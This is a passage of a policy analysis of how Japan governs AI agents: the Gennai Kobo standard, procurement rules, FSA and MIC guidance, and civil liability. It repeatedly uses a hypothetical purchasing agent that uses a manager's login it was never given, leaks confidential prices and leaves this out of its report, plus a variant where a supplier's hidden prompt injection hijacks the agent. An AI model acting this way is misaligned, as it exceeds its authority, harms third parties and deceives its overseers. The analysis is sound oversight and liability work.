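Checking long tasks will be particularly hard. Suppose an agent in Gennai Kobo takes 200 steps and an official spends 30 seconds checking each one. The review would take 100 minutes, nearly as much time as the agency estimates the average user saves in a week. Most officials will presumably check only the result and a few of the steps. They may catch a wrong figure this way, but they would probably not notice if the agent had produced a good result by improper means.

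The ban on running processes that one does not understand has a similar weakness. An official with no training in programming can understand what an agent is supposed to do without being able to read the commands it runs. If the agency enforced the ban literally, few ordinary staff could use Gennai Kobo, although the agency wants them to. Many officials will ask the agent to explain its commands, but MIC and METI have warned that a language model's explanation may sound plausible without being accurate.

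The literacy check and the manager's confirmation reduce the risk by keeping people who know nothing about the stronger environment from using it. They are also better than an on-screen warning, which users can accept without reading. But the literacy check tests what officials know beforehand, so it can't show how carefully they will read a result after reading dozens of others that week. The principle of using AI actively could make them less careful if a ministry rewards staff for how much they use Gennai.

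Giving the user some of these tasks makes sense because the official knows the work best and may be the only person who can tell that a draft misstates a policy. The Digital Agency applies this reasoning to its tool for drafting the government's answers to questions in the Diet, which it opened to Gennai's users as a trial on 30 October. Officials still decide how to interpret policy and what the answer says. Human approval works fairly well there because the tool only produces text, which an expert reads before anyone uses it. Approval works less well when an agent acts before the official sees the result.

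The duties on users include prevention, observation and control under J-AISI's classification, but people have to carry out most of them by hand. The agency could make the standard much stronger by building some of these duties into the software. For example, officials already have to define the information and outside connections an agent will use before they use Gennai Kobo. If the software then blocked everything else, officials would not have to notice when an agent went beyond those limits.

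### The guideline for buying and using generative AI

The Gennai standard covers one platform. *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) sets the rules for other AI systems that ministries buy or build. The steering committee of the government's council on digital policy adopted this guideline on 27 May 2025 and revised it on 12 June 2026.

Despite its name, the guideline is binding inside the government. The committee classes the whole document as "Normative", meaning that it contains rules that ministries must follow when they develop and manage government information systems. MIC's 2026 white paper describes the guideline more loosely, as showing officials the thinking behind the rules, but the committee's own label is better evidence of its status.

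The guideline covers an AI system from planning and purchase through development, operation and everyday use, as well as how to respond to problems specific to generative AI. It also sets up oversight, including the chief AI officers and the procedure for high-risk uses that the Gennai standard relies on.

In the Gennai trial, each ministry's chief AI officer sets its approach to AI and both promotes and oversees its use. The guideline treats promotion and risk management as parts of one task. Combining them is practical, because an officer who only had to prevent accidents might reject every proposal. But it also means that officers have a reason to be lenient with doubtful projects when their ministry wants to show progress on AI.

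An advisory board provides a second opinion. The agenda for its 10 March 2026 meeting included a summary of the ministries' regular reports on their generative AI systems and a draft of the June revision, according to the Digital Agency's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026). The board publishes a summary of its discussions but withholds some papers so that members can speak freely. The papers withheld in March included draft advice on intellectual property and on terms of use for AI systems that the government offers to the public, so companies that may have to meet the resulting conditions could not see them.

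In June the committee extended the guideline to more kinds of generative AI and updated it to reflect the AI Basic Plan and the guideline under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act. It also revised its definition of a "generative AI system" and added definitions of a "generative AI model" and of "training". Ministries often buy one company's system that runs on another company's model, and the definitions help them specify which company a condition applies to. A ministry may also want to forbid both companies from training a model on its data, which is difficult if the parties disagree about what counts as training.

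Neither version of the guideline lists agents among its keywords, though the keywords include high-risk AI and procurement risk. By October the government was considering rules on what agents may access and when staff must confirm their actions. 日本時事新聞 reported on 13 October that one proposal would have staff confirm operations that cannot be undone, such as sending money. Meanwhile, MIC and METI are revising their advice to businesses on agents. A week after the newspaper's report, the Digital Agency started rolling out Agent Chat, so officials began using agents before the government had settled its general rules for them.

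The proposal is good because it would leave less to the user's judgement. Which points for a check count as "appropriate" under the standard depends on who is deciding, while an agency can list most irreversible operations in advance and program the software to wait for approval before each one. There would also be fairly few such operations, so officials would have time to study each request.

The effect of requiring confirmation for irreversible actions depends on which actions the government counts as irreversible. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can take back a price list once a supplier has read it. If the rule covered only payments and deletions, it would miss the most common form of insider-style damage, which is sending information outside the ministry. Requiring confirmation for every message would produce too many requests, so a reasonable compromise might be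 to require it only when an agent sends non-public information to someone outside the government.

### How the rules reach suppliers

Neither text gives the government power over companies that do not work for it. The guideline tells ministries how to buy AI, and its requirements bind a supplier only when a ministry writes them into a contract. A ministry might require a supplier to keep logs, to report incidents within a day or not to train on the ministry's data. A supplier that failed to meet these terms would be in breach of contract, even though the AI Promotion Act has no penalties. This gives companies that want government work a strong reason to comply.

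Such contracts can involve many suppliers, as Gennai shows. In spring 2026, its chatbot ran on models from Anthropic and Amazon, while NTT Data was developing the underlying system and KDDI was supporting users. The agency had also signed contracts with NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks to try out their Japanese models. The agency wants to be able to replace any model and to keep working if a foreign company cuts off access. Being able to switch also gives it more influence over suppliers' terms.

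Contracts also have limits. A ministry that buys a finished system usually has no direct contract with the company that trained the model, so it has to rely on its supplier to pass on the conditions. A large foreign developer may refuse to change its standard terms for one customer. And a contract helps only with problems that the supplier or the ministry can detect.

### Releasing the agents as open source

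The Digital Agency plans to release Agent Chat and Gennai Kobo as open-source software around February 2027. Anyone will be able to use, change and redistribute them for free, including commercially. The agency released part of Gennai as open source on 24 April 2026, mainly so that local governments could build similar platforms. Gennai is for national bodies, although the agency lent it to local governments and other organisations for 64 days after an earthquake in Kumamoto.

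The release could spread good practice. A town hall or small manufacturer that could not build its own agent platform could use one designed for government, and outside researchers could look for faults in the code. The agency also presents the Gennai standard as a model for organisations that want to adopt agents.

Outside the government, the standard is only a reference. Many of the safeguards are not part of the software, so a company that installs Gennai Kobo will have to find its own managers, run its own literacy checks and decide who receives a report when an agent misbehaves. It may also have to maintain the software, because the agency promised to fix faults in the April release for the time being but did not guarantee permanent maintenance. Unfixed faults would be a bigger problem in agents than in chatbots, because an attacker can do more with a program that runs commands and visits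 websites.

### The purchasing agent in a ministry

The standard does not apply to the manufacturer in the example, but a ministry could run a similar agent. Suppose an official uses Gennai Kobo to look for cheaper office furniture. The agent finds a manager's login in a shared folder, opens a confidential list of the prices the ministry pays its suppliers, and enters those prices into a form on one supplier's website. It then reports a lower offer without explaining how it obtained the offer.

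The official would have had to define in advance what information the agent could use and what outside connections it could make. If the software enforced those limits, the agent could not have opened the price list or reached the supplier's form, but it could have ignored limits that existed only in its instructions. The official would also have had to check the agent's work at suitable points. The manufacturer's practice of letting an agent send every message without anyone reading it first is compatible with the AI Guidelines for Business but would be hard to defend under the standard.

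If the official noticed something abnormal after the prices were disclosed, they would have to stop the agent and report to a manager, which is more than the manufacturer has to do. But a good offer from a known supplier looks normal, so it would not by itself trigger this duty.

The proposed rule on irreversible operations would have stopped the agent in time only if it also covered sending confidential information.

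In the variant, the supplier hides an instruction on its website and the agent follows it. Under the standard, officials are supposed to watch for prompt injection, but an agent that visits dozens of sites reads far more than its user does, and officials cannot spot instructions in text they never see. The standard would still make the official responsible for the final decision to buy the furniture, even though the supplier had hijacked the agent.

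## Agent risks in finance and critical infrastructure

Supervisors can give binding orders to banks, insurers, telecoms carriers and power companies, so these companies take guidance on AI more seriously than an ordinary manufacturer does, even where the law does not require them to follow it. In March 2026 the Financial Services Agency (FSA) published a paper on AI in finance, and MIC published a guideline on protecting AI systems from attack. Neither covers an agent that misuses its access without an attacker's help. From April, the government focused mostly on the danger of attackers using AI to find flaws in software.

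### What a supervisor can do

Under the Banking Act, the FSA can demand reports from a bank, inspect it and order it to change how it operates. In serious cases it can suspend the bank's business or revoke its licence. Other ministries have comparable powers over infrastructure companies, though the details vary by sector.

The FSA already uses its powers when people misuse their access. In 2026 it ordered MetLife's Japanese business to report on employees who had improperly taken customer data from partner banks while on secondment, according to Regulation Asia's *Financial Services Agency* page. The FSA would not need a new AI law to demand a similar report if a bank's AI agent misused its access.

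The government wants to keep relying on these powers. The panel whose report preceded the AI Promotion Act recommended that each ministry keep handling AI in essential services, including some financial services, under its existing laws and guidelines. Ministries would consider new rules only if the existing ones could not deal with a risk that appeared.

### The FSA's discussion paper

The FSA's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026) draws on a survey of 130 financial firms in late 2024 and a forum with industry in 2025. The FSA states that the paper is not a supervisory standard or a list of required measures. The FSA worries at least as much about firms that are too timid, and warns of the "risk of not taking on challenges". It promises that if an experiment goes wrong, it will look for a solution through dialogue and will not intimidate firms.

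But the FSA also calls itself technology-neutral, meaning existing law applies whether or not a firm uses AI. The paper creates no new duties, but a bank that breaches an existing one can't use an AI agent's actions as an excuse.

The paper devotes less than a page to agents, and most of that covers their potential benefits. Forum participants hoped that several agents working together could automate many financial processes and ease labour shortages. In a later passage, the most practical one on agents, the FSA describes a platform then under construction to manage agents' performance, running costs and permissions, and to keep an inventory of them. Other firms should probably copy the inventory first, because a bank can't restrict an agent it doesn't know it has. The FSA presents the platform only as an example.

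In a 2024 survey, most firms that used generative AI to draft documents such as internal loan proposals required a person to be involved. Most also had staff check the AI's output before it reached a customer. By August 2025, at least one service had gone further, using an AI avatar to handle enquiries and changes of address. The Financial Services Agency (FSA) does not insist on a human check in any of these cases, arguing that people make mistakes too, so it would be wrong to demand that AI never does. This is reasonable for a single answer to a customer, but less so for an agent that could repeat the same mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone notices.

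The forum's suggestions for customer services include letting customers switch to a person at any time, saving conversations and monitoring them for bad advice. These safeguards suit AI that talks to customers, but some agents abroad already trade on customers' behalf. In late March 2026 the American broker Public launched agents that watch the market and trade when an investor's conditions are met, without a person approving each trade. Japanese firms are still some way from offering such agents, according to the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute's *AIエージェントは資産運用の「実行役」になれるのか* (2026).

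Japan's securities law was also written with human salespeople in mind, as the institute points out in *AI時代の金融商品取引規制* (2026). The FSA has begun to adapt the law, saying it will judge case by case whether an AI's recommendation counts as soliciting a customer.

### Outside suppliers and responsibility

Few financial firms can build a large language model, so nearly all depend on outside suppliers. Just over 40% of the firms in the survey said that choosing suitable suppliers was a problem. One firm told the FSA that different companies may design, program and maintain a system, so a bank has to settle who is responsible for what in each product. Another said that generative AI is so hard to verify that, after a major incident, the parties might be unable to establish the cause or divide the responsibility.

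The FSA does not propose a standard division of responsibility between financial firms and their AI suppliers. It reports that firms apply their existing outsourcing controls, and says their staff need to know enough about AI to deal with suppliers. For important decisions such as lending, the firm itself must be able to check and explain whether the decision was reasonable, using evidence such as the documents the AI consulted, the instructions it received and records of its output.

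Dependence on a few suppliers also creates a risk for the whole financial system, as the Financial Stability Board, an international body, warned in 2024. Regulation Asia reports that the FSA plans a shared conversational agent for customer service at around 100 regional institutions. This may add to the risk because a single flaw could affect all of them at once, though small banks would probably get a better-tested agent than they could build alone.

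If the FSA finds a serious gap in the rules, it intends to revise its principles and guidelines first, though it does not rule out legislation. Singapore's regulator moved faster, proposing guidelines on AI risk management for financial firms in November 2025.

### If a bank ran the purchasing agent

Suppose that a bank or securities firm runs the purchasing agent from the first section, and the agent again uses a manager's login to open a confidential file and sends it to someone who shouldn't have it. The rules that apply depend mainly on what is in the file:

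| Contents of the file | Main existing rules | What the firm would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' personal data | The privacy act, and for banks the Banking Act | That it protected the data and supervised any AI supplier that handled it |
| Undisclosed information about a listed company, held by a securities firm | Rules under the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act | That it took "necessary and appropriate" measures to prevent unfair trading |
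| A securities client's non-public information, sent to a company in the same group | Restrictions on sharing under the same act | That an exception applied, such as system maintenance with safeguards against leaks |
| The prices a bank pays its own suppliers | No rule specific to this information | That its general internal controls were adequate, if the FSA asked |

These rules apply whatever the cause, so the FSA could act before anyone had worked out why the agent did it. The rules do not specify which folders an agent may open or when it must wait for approval.

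Undisclosed company information may be the hardest to protect. The securities industry's own rules call for separating the departments that hold it from the others, for instance physically. But an agent with access to both sides could still read about a planned takeover while summarising one department's files and use the information in a task for another. In its paper, the FSA discusses the related question of whether data scientists may analyse customer conversations that could contain such information. It says that giving them access is not automatically a breach, and that the purpose and the procedures matter. A firm could reasonably consider both before giving an agent access.

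The original price list falls into the last row, where the rules are weakest. The FSA could still demand an explanation from a bank, but not from the manufacturer.

### MIC's guideline on attacks against AI

MIC's guideline on technical measures for AI security, *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), is for AI developers and AI providers in every sector. It concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service, because an attacker can carry out both just by giving an AI system text. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends requests that need so much computing power that the system slows down, stops or becomes too expensive to run. The guideline deals more briefly with tampered training data and models, and with attempts to copy a model by questioning it repeatedly.

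The main defences are:

- Developers train the model to resist harmful instructions and to give some instructions, such as the provider's, priority over others.
- Providers check what users type, what the model reads from outside and what it produces. They also keep secrets such as access keys out of the model's standing instructions.
- Providers apply least privilege to the software that connects the model to other systems, and limit the documents it can consult according to the user's role.
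- Both keep audit logs, limit the number of requests and check that the components they use are trustworthy.

MIC recommends combining these defences because none works every time. It mentions an online game in which Japan's National Institute of Informatics collected more than 58,000 attempts to trick a language model, about 15% of which succeeded. That rate does not measure how well any company's system would resist attacks, but an attacker can try many times.

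The guideline is voluntary, and MIC says it does not determine who is responsible for a threat. It may still matter in court, because Japanese law protects a trade secret only if it is useful, not publicly known, and managed as a secret by its owner. MIC believes data leaked by an AI system could still meet the last condition if the system had the recommended defences and managed the data properly. A company that wants to protect a confidential price list therefore has a legal reason to ask its provider about these defences.

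### Why MIC left out agents

MIC excluded AI agents from the guideline, reasoning that the technology is changing too fast to settle which threats and defences are specific to agents. It accepts that agents may bring threats that are more serious or different in kind. Several companies objected during the public consultation, as MIC's published replies show. Cisco called the exclusion contradictory because the guideline already covers software that connects a model to outside systems, and feeding the results back to that software in a loop would produce an agent. Fujitsu made a similar point about the software's ability to use tools.

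MIC answered that this software follows a plan set in advance, while an agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. The distinction is real, but it doesn't justify giving no advice on agents. Four days after publishing the guideline, MIC released version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business with METI, and that document does advise on agents. MIC's caution makes more sense for detailed technical instructions, which may soon be out of date, than for basics such as least privilege.

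Palo Alto Networks, a security company, came closest to describing the agent itself as a source of harm. It argued that the danger had shifted from flaws in a system's inputs and outputs to failures in an agent's behaviour. It called for each agent to have its own identity and narrow permissions, for no single agent to hold too much power, and for companies to monitor running agents for abnormal behaviour. The company sells products for this, but J-AISI recommends much the same measures. MIC said only that it would consider the comments in future policy.

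All the main threats in the guideline begin with an attacker. After a comment from PwC, MIC added a footnote about human mistakes, such as wrong settings, but not about misbehaviour by the AI system. If a provider applied the guideline to the purchasing agent anyway, it would help most in the variant where a supplier plants an instruction in an email. MIC gives a doctored email as an example of prompt injection, and checks on outside material might catch it. In the original case, there is no malicious text to find and role-based limits would fail once the agent used the manager's login, so the only remaining safeguard would be the check on what the system sends out.

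### The response to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. This ability can help defenders repair their systems but can also help attackers break in, so Anthropic limited access to organisations such as large technology companies and infrastructure operators.

METI met infrastructure operators on 1 May. On 12 May, Prime Minister Takaichi told her ministers to act as soon as possible (Jiji Press, *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*, 2026). The same day, the finance minister announced a working group of 36 entities, including banks and the Bank of Japan, to build a shared understanding of the threat (Okasaka, *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*, 2026).

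The government adopted a wider package on 18 May for operators in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. Finance was to go first, as an example for the other sectors. The package, called Project YATA-Shield, also includes warnings to software companies, technical support from J-AISI and closer work with foreign governments, according to the health ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. MIC separately set up a study group on what telecoms carriers and others should do about cyberattacks. It aims to finish its report by the end of 2026, according to MIC's *Holding of the "Study Group on Measures Against Sophisticated and Complex Cyberattacks"* (2026).

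Operators were to fix known flaws quickly, starting with the riskiest, and prepare for attacks that succeed. On 28 May, the transport ministry told infrastructure companies that their managers should treat security as a necessary investment and provide money and staff for it. It also asked for basic measures such as backups, monitoring and plans to keep services running.

The FSA, METI, MIC and other bodies made these points to operators in a joint alert on 18 May. They worded it as a request, although several of them could have issued orders. A request was probably faster, and it may work almost as well, because the FSA could ask a bank why it had ignored the warning if an attacker later exploited a flaw the bank had left open.

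### Attackers' agents and a company's own agents

The measures against Mythos are mainly meant to keep attackers out. An attacker's agent starts outside the company and usually needs a software flaw or a stolen password to get in, so fixing software quickly makes it harder to break in. The purchasing agent was already inside and exploited no software flaw, so these fixes would not have stopped it.

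Some of the advice helps with both. In the joint alert, which the health ministry published, the government recommends "zero trust", in which a company checks every access attempt, including from inside its own network. It also recommends searching for suspicious activity on the assumption that an intruder has already got in. A company that followed both recommendations would have a fair chance of noticing that a purchasing program was using a manager's login.

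The alert could also increase the risk from companies' own agents, because it encourages operators to use advanced AI to detect threats, find flaws and respond to incidents. Such an agent may need access to source code, security settings and logs from the whole network. If it exceeded its authority, it could do far more damage than the purchasing agent. The government tells operators to manage the risks of leaks and of outsiders training AI on their data. An agent could also cause harm without leaking anything, for example by wrongly shutting down a power company's control system and cutting off customers.

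Requiring a person to approve every defensive action would be safer but might be too slow. Palo Alto Networks told MIC of an attack using AI agents that took about 25 minutes from scouting the target to breaking in. An operator could let its agent take a few easily reversed emergency steps, such as suspending one account, but require an engineer's approval for any change to the systems that run the service.

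## Who is liable when an agent causes damage

A company can ignore most of Japan's advice on agents without penalty, but it can still be sued. Japan has no special liability law for AI, so courts would apply the ordinary rules on contracts, negligence and defective products. There is very little case law on how those rules apply to AI. METI published its interpretation in April 2026, and in November a government panel began discussing whether the existing rules are enough.

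Nobody can sue the agent itself. Matsushita explains that an agent is not a legal person under Japanese law, so responsibility for what it does falls on a developer, provider or user. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity and responsible for a discount it had wrongly promised. The tribunal rejected the argument, and a Japanese court would probably do the same.

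### Four routes to compensation

**Breach of contract.** If the injured company has a contract with the company it blames, it would normally claim breach of contract first. It has to show what the other company promised, that the promise was broken, and that this caused a loss. The contract may cap or exclude compensation.

**Negligence.** Article 709 of the Civil Code applies even between strangers. The claimant has to prove four things:

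- The defendant could have foreseen the damage and failed in a duty to avoid it.
- The defendant infringed an interest that the law protects, such as property or bodily safety.
- The claimant suffered a loss.
- The negligence caused the infringement.

Negligence is the hardest of these to apply to an agent, because the rule was designed for human decisions and there may have been none just before the damage.

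**Employer's liability.** Under Article 715, an employer pays for damage that its employees wrongfully cause at work. This probably does not extend to agents, because a court would have to find the agent itself at fault, which makes little sense for something that has no legal duties. In METI's examples, the employer is liable for the actions of a person, such as a driver who follows an AI's route onto a road too narrow for the truck. A company may therefore be liable for an employee who set up an agent carelessly.

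**Product liability.** Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product harms someone's life, body or property, and the claimant does not have to prove negligence. The Act covers only movable goods, so it applies to a robot that contains AI but not to an agent supplied as software. The EU has extended its own product liability rules to software.

### How much checking a user owes

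METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) does not bind the courts. A study group of ten experts, which first met in August 2025, produced the guidance. In its slides for that meeting, METI explained that it was concerned that unclear law discouraged companies from using AI and that nobody knew how the AI Guidelines for Business related to liability. According to the group's minutes, a member objected to calling the result "rules" because the group did not intend to change existing concepts such as negligence.

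METI's answer to how much a company must check depends on whether the AI assists a person's judgement or replaces it.

If the AI only assists, a person makes the final decision and must take as much care as they would without AI. METI gives the example of a lawyer who asks an AI system for precedents, trusts the answer because it agrees with the lawyer's own view, and loses the case because many of the precedents don't exist. METI thinks the lawyer would probably be liable. The companies behind the AI probably would not be, as long as they had clearly explained its limits.

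If the AI replaces a person's judgement, METI draws on two Supreme Court cases about cash machines. In 1993 the court let a bank rely on its disclaimer after an unauthorised person withdrew money with a genuine card and the correct PIN. In 2003 it held that a bank must take care over the whole system to prevent such withdrawals as far as possible. No bank employee looks at each withdrawal, so the court considered how well the bank had set up and run its machines. By analogy, a company using AI in this way must build a sound work process and operate it carefully, but it doesn't have to catch every bad output.

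This standard is attractive to anyone running an agent, but the AI has to pass two tests to qualify:

- **Necessity:** the AI brings benefits that would be hard to achieve if a person made the final decision, for example because there are too many cases for staff to handle.
- **Accuracy and safety:** the whole process, including any human checks, works at least as well as a reasonable person doing the same job.

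METI believes most AI today only assists people, so a company can't lower its duty of care just by removing the human check. If the AI fails either test, the company may have been negligent in removing that check.

METI's approach seems sensible because it gives companies a reason to design a good process instead of having someone approve everything unread. A member of the study group said that people tend to pay less attention when they work with advanced AI, so a professional who misses its mistake is not necessarily negligent. But the accuracy test works poorly for insider-style misbehaviour. An agent could negotiate better prices than any human buyer in 999 deals and leak a confidential file in the next. It isn't obvious how a court should compare that record with a person's.

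### Following the guidelines helps, but doesn't settle the matter

METI says that neither following nor ignoring the AI Guidelines for Business proves anything by itself. A company that follows them can still use this as evidence. If it analysed the risks properly and an unusual one still caused damage, its analysis suggests that the damage was hard to foresee. If it took reasonable measures against the risks it did expect, a court is less likely to find that it failed to avoid the damage. Checking whether a supplier has a certificate for managing AI, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, may also count in a user's favour.

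This supports Kozuka's argument that the guidelines could shape what courts expect. It also means that as the ministries describe more risks, companies will find it harder to argue that they did not foresee the damage. Version 1.2 warns that an agent may do things people did not intend, so a company that has read it can hardly claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable. Its defence would then depend on what it did about the risk.

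Only one of METI's seven hypothetical cases is about an agent. In that case, a company that sells online courses uses an agent for customer support. A customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy, and the agent answers yes because of something it found on the internet, although the company's own records show that it doesn't. METI would ask whether the company had designed the system to answer this question accurately, whether such questions should have gone to staff, and whether the company had told customers that an AI was answering and might be wrong.

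That agent made an error and did not misuse its access. METI says it is too early to set out liability for agents in detail, but one of its points matters for misalignment. If an agent tends to behave unexpectedly and its business user can't easily deal with the resulting risks, the company that developed and supplied it may have to build in safeguards, and a warning in the manual might not be enough.

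The guidance also has two gaps that affect the purchasing agent. The study group did not consider cases where the developer, provider and business user are three separate companies. It also mostly left out damage to the business user itself, because that depends on the contract.

### How contracts shift the risk

Companies can increase, limit or waive liability between themselves by contract. For such contracts, METI refers them to its older contract guidelines and to the checklist for contracts on AI use and development that it published in February 2025. According to METI's liability guidance, whether a customer can recover money from its AI supplier depends on what performance and quality they agreed on, what the supplier owes if the AI falls short, and what the disclaimers exclude.

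Contract disclaimers may matter most in deciding who is liable. A member of the study group said that such contracts usually make the supplier liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. If so, the customer normally bears the cost of the supplier's ordinary mistakes.

A small manufacturer probably can't persuade a large provider to drop such a clause. It may have more success asking for complete logs and prompt notice of incidents. These could be more useful than a higher cap on compensation, because without them the manufacturer may be unable to prove anything. A contract also binds only the companies that signed it, so the manufacturer and its provider can't waive the claims of a supplier whose prices the agent leaked.

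### The government panel on AI liability

The law firm Kitahama's *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026) noted in April that there had not been enough discussion of who is responsible when an agent makes a contract its user did not want. The new panel is meant to address this question. It has 12 members, including legal scholars, lawyers and executives of AI companies. Shishido, who also leads the working group on amending the AI Promotion Act, chairs the panel, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Observers include the justice ministry, the Consumer Affairs Agency and METI.

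At the first meeting, on 24 November, officials presented the case of a person who tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and lets it pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen. 日本時事新聞 reported that the officials listed duties for everyone on the buyer's side. The developer should design the ordering function properly, the provider should explain and design its service well, and the user should manage permissions and check purchases, but the officials did not say who should pay.

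If a human assistant had placed the order, Article 99 of the Civil Code would bind the user to a contract the assistant made within their authority. Article 110 could bind the user even if the assistant exceeded that authority, provided the seller had good reason to believe the authority existed. An online shop that receives a valid order and payment has no way of knowing about the limit, so if a court applied Article 110 by analogy to an AI agent's order, the user would probably have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the provider. It is not settled whether a court would do so, because the agent is not a legal representative.

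The panel is also due to discuss transactions between agents, compensation for victims, insurance, accident investigations, and the IDs and logs needed to reconstruct what an agent did. The officials start from the principle that people bear final responsibility, and want to prevent a "vacuum" in which nobody is responsible. The panel scheduled its second meeting for 3 December. It will continue working on liability in 2027 and aims to report around June, in time for the next AI Basic Plan.

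Companies mainly want predictability, and have asked the government to clarify which AI services existing law allows. 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026) reported that experts on the panel's parent council also want the government to settle who is bound by an agent's contracts.

Consumers' interests have come up mostly in a separate panel under the Cabinet Office's Consumer Commission. Tokutsu, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, told the panel on 5 November that an agent's provider or sponsors may have different interests from its user, according to 日本時事新聞's *「AI対AI」時代の消費者保護* (2026). For example, a shopping agent could stay within its budget but favour a sponsor's products. The buyer might never notice, and so never claim compensation. In a draft outline on 26 November, the panel's secretariat called for protection in advance that does not depend on consumers recognising the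 harm, 日本時事新聞 reported. The same reasoning applies to a company whose agent hides a leak.

Shishido had already argued in July for reforming regulation, sanctions and liability together, in *第14回デジタル行財政改革会議における意見* (2026). He wanted to apply more widely the lessons from the planned investigation system for self-driving accidents. This could help with a problem METI's study group noticed: a company may prefer to settle rather than disclose evidence, which compensates the victim but prevents others from learning what went wrong.

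### Who could sue over the purchasing agent

Suppose the manufacturer's other suppliers discover that the purchasing agent gave their prices to a competitor. If their supply contracts require the manufacturer to keep prices confidential, their best claim is against the manufacturer for breach of contract. They would have to show that the prices came from the manufacturer and that they lost money as a result. Saying that an agent sent the email would not help the manufacturer much, because it chose to let the agent handle its correspondence.

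Without a confidentiality clause, the suppliers would have to prove negligence. The manufacturer's position is weak here too, because its agent wrote to only a handful of suppliers and a buyer could have read the emails in a few minutes. The agent would therefore probably fail METI's necessity test, and a court would then ask why nobody read the emails. Even if the agent passed, leaving a manager's login in a folder it could open was poor design. If an employee carelessly left the login there, the manufacturer might also be liable as the employer.

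Proving the loss would be harder. Only one supplier could have won the order, so at most one can claim the lost profit, and that supplier must show that it would have won without the leak. The others have still been harmed, because a competitor now knows their prices, but that harm is difficult to quantify.

The manufacturer could try to recover the cost from the AI provider under their contract. It would argue that an agent should not use a login nobody gave it, or omit from its report that it did so. The provider would reply that the manufacturer had left the login accessible to the agent, and would point to its disclaimer. To overcome a typical disclaimer, the manufacturer would need evidence of gross negligence, for example that other customers had reported the same behaviour and the provider had done nothing.

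The AI developer is probably the hardest to sue. The manufacturer and its suppliers are unlikely to have a contract with the developer, and the Product Liability Act doesn't cover its software. They would have to prove that the developer knew, or should have known, that its model tended to exceed its authority, and that it failed to take reasonable precautions or warn the provider. If the developer is foreign, they could probably still sue in Japan because the damage happened there, and Japanese law would normally apply.

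The most useful evidence would be the developer's test results. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and if a defendant refuses, the court may accept the claimant's account of what they contain. But the developer can object that the documents contain technical secrets, and the court then weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. Japanese courts have sometimes made such cases easier for claimants by presuming negligence, for instance when a doctor ignored the precautions on a drug's package insert. METI would consider such a presumption for AI only in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to life, so a commercial dispute, such as one over the price of steel bolts, is unlikely to qualify.

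The supplier that received the list is also hard to sue in the original case, because it can say it believed the manufacturer had decided to share the prices. The order is probably still valid, because buying parts from a known supplier at a lower price was within the agent's instructions.

The manufacturer would therefore probably bear most of the cost. This usefully gives the manufacturer a strong reason to restrict its agent, but it gives the developer little reason to fix the model, which only the developer can do.

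### The records that would decide the case

None of these claims would get far without records, and most of them are in the hands of the companies being sued:

| Record | What it could prove | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent email with its attachment | That the list left the company, when, and to whom | Manufacturer |
| Access log linking the login to a program | That the agent opened the list, and not the manager | Manufacturer, if it set up such a log |
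| Instructions and permission settings | What the agent was allowed to do | Manufacturer and provider |
| History of the agent's actions | Which files it read, and in what order | Provider |
| Original incoming emails, including hidden text | Whether someone planted an instruction | Manufacturer |
| Test results and earlier incident reports | Whether the problem was already known | Developer and provider |

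The access log also protects the manager, because the manager's login would otherwise be the only trace. Matsushita describes a similar danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had no real chance to control.

Matsushita also discusses tamper-proof digital credentials that would record who gave an agent its authority and for what purpose. They could show that the manufacturer authorised the agent to place orders but not to use the manager's login. The technology is at an early stage, and it is unclear who should issue the credentials or whether they would stay valid after a model update.

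### If the supplier planted the instruction

In the variant, the supplier deliberately caused the leak, so it would be the main defendant. The manufacturer and the other suppliers would have to prove that this supplier planted the instruction and that the agent acted on it, but not that the supplier was careless. The original email would show the hidden text, and the agent's action history would show whether the agent read it before opening the price list. The manufacturer should preserve both immediately, because a routine clean-up of old emails could delete evidence its case depends on.

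The manufacturer might still owe compensation to the other suppliers. Under Article 719 of the Civil Code, several parties can be jointly liable for the same damage even if they did not plan it together. Each owes the full amount, and they settle their shares afterwards. So the other suppliers could collect everything from the manufacturer, which would then have to recover the money from the supplier that attacked it. If that supplier is bankrupt, the manufacturer bears the loss.

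To avoid this, the manufacturer would have to show that it was not negligent. The cash-machine cases support that argument better here than in the original case. A bank with reasonable security isn't automatically liable for what a thief does. But prompt injection is a known risk, so a court would want to see what the manufacturer had done about it.

Claims against the provider and developer would also be easier, because MIC has published specific defences against prompt injection and a claimant could ask which of them the two companies had used. No comparable list exists for misalignment, so in the original case the claimant would first have to convince the court of what a careful developer should have done.

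The manufacturer might also try to cancel the order by arguing that the supplier obtained it by fraud. The Civil Code allows this when one party deceives another into making a contract. Here the supplier deceived only the AI agent, and no person at the manufacturer read the email, so a court would have to decide whether deceiving a company's AI agent counts as deceiving the company.

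## What Japanese companies do, and why they follow non-binding guidance

Many Japanese companies have written internal AI rules and set up departments or committees to apply them, often using the AI Guidelines for Business as a reference. They have told the government much more about this organisational work than about how they control agents. Fewer than half of the respondents to the government's survey had used the guidelines. Companies that follow them often seem to have a further reason, such as a regulator with power over them or a customer who insists on it.

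### How many companies use agents

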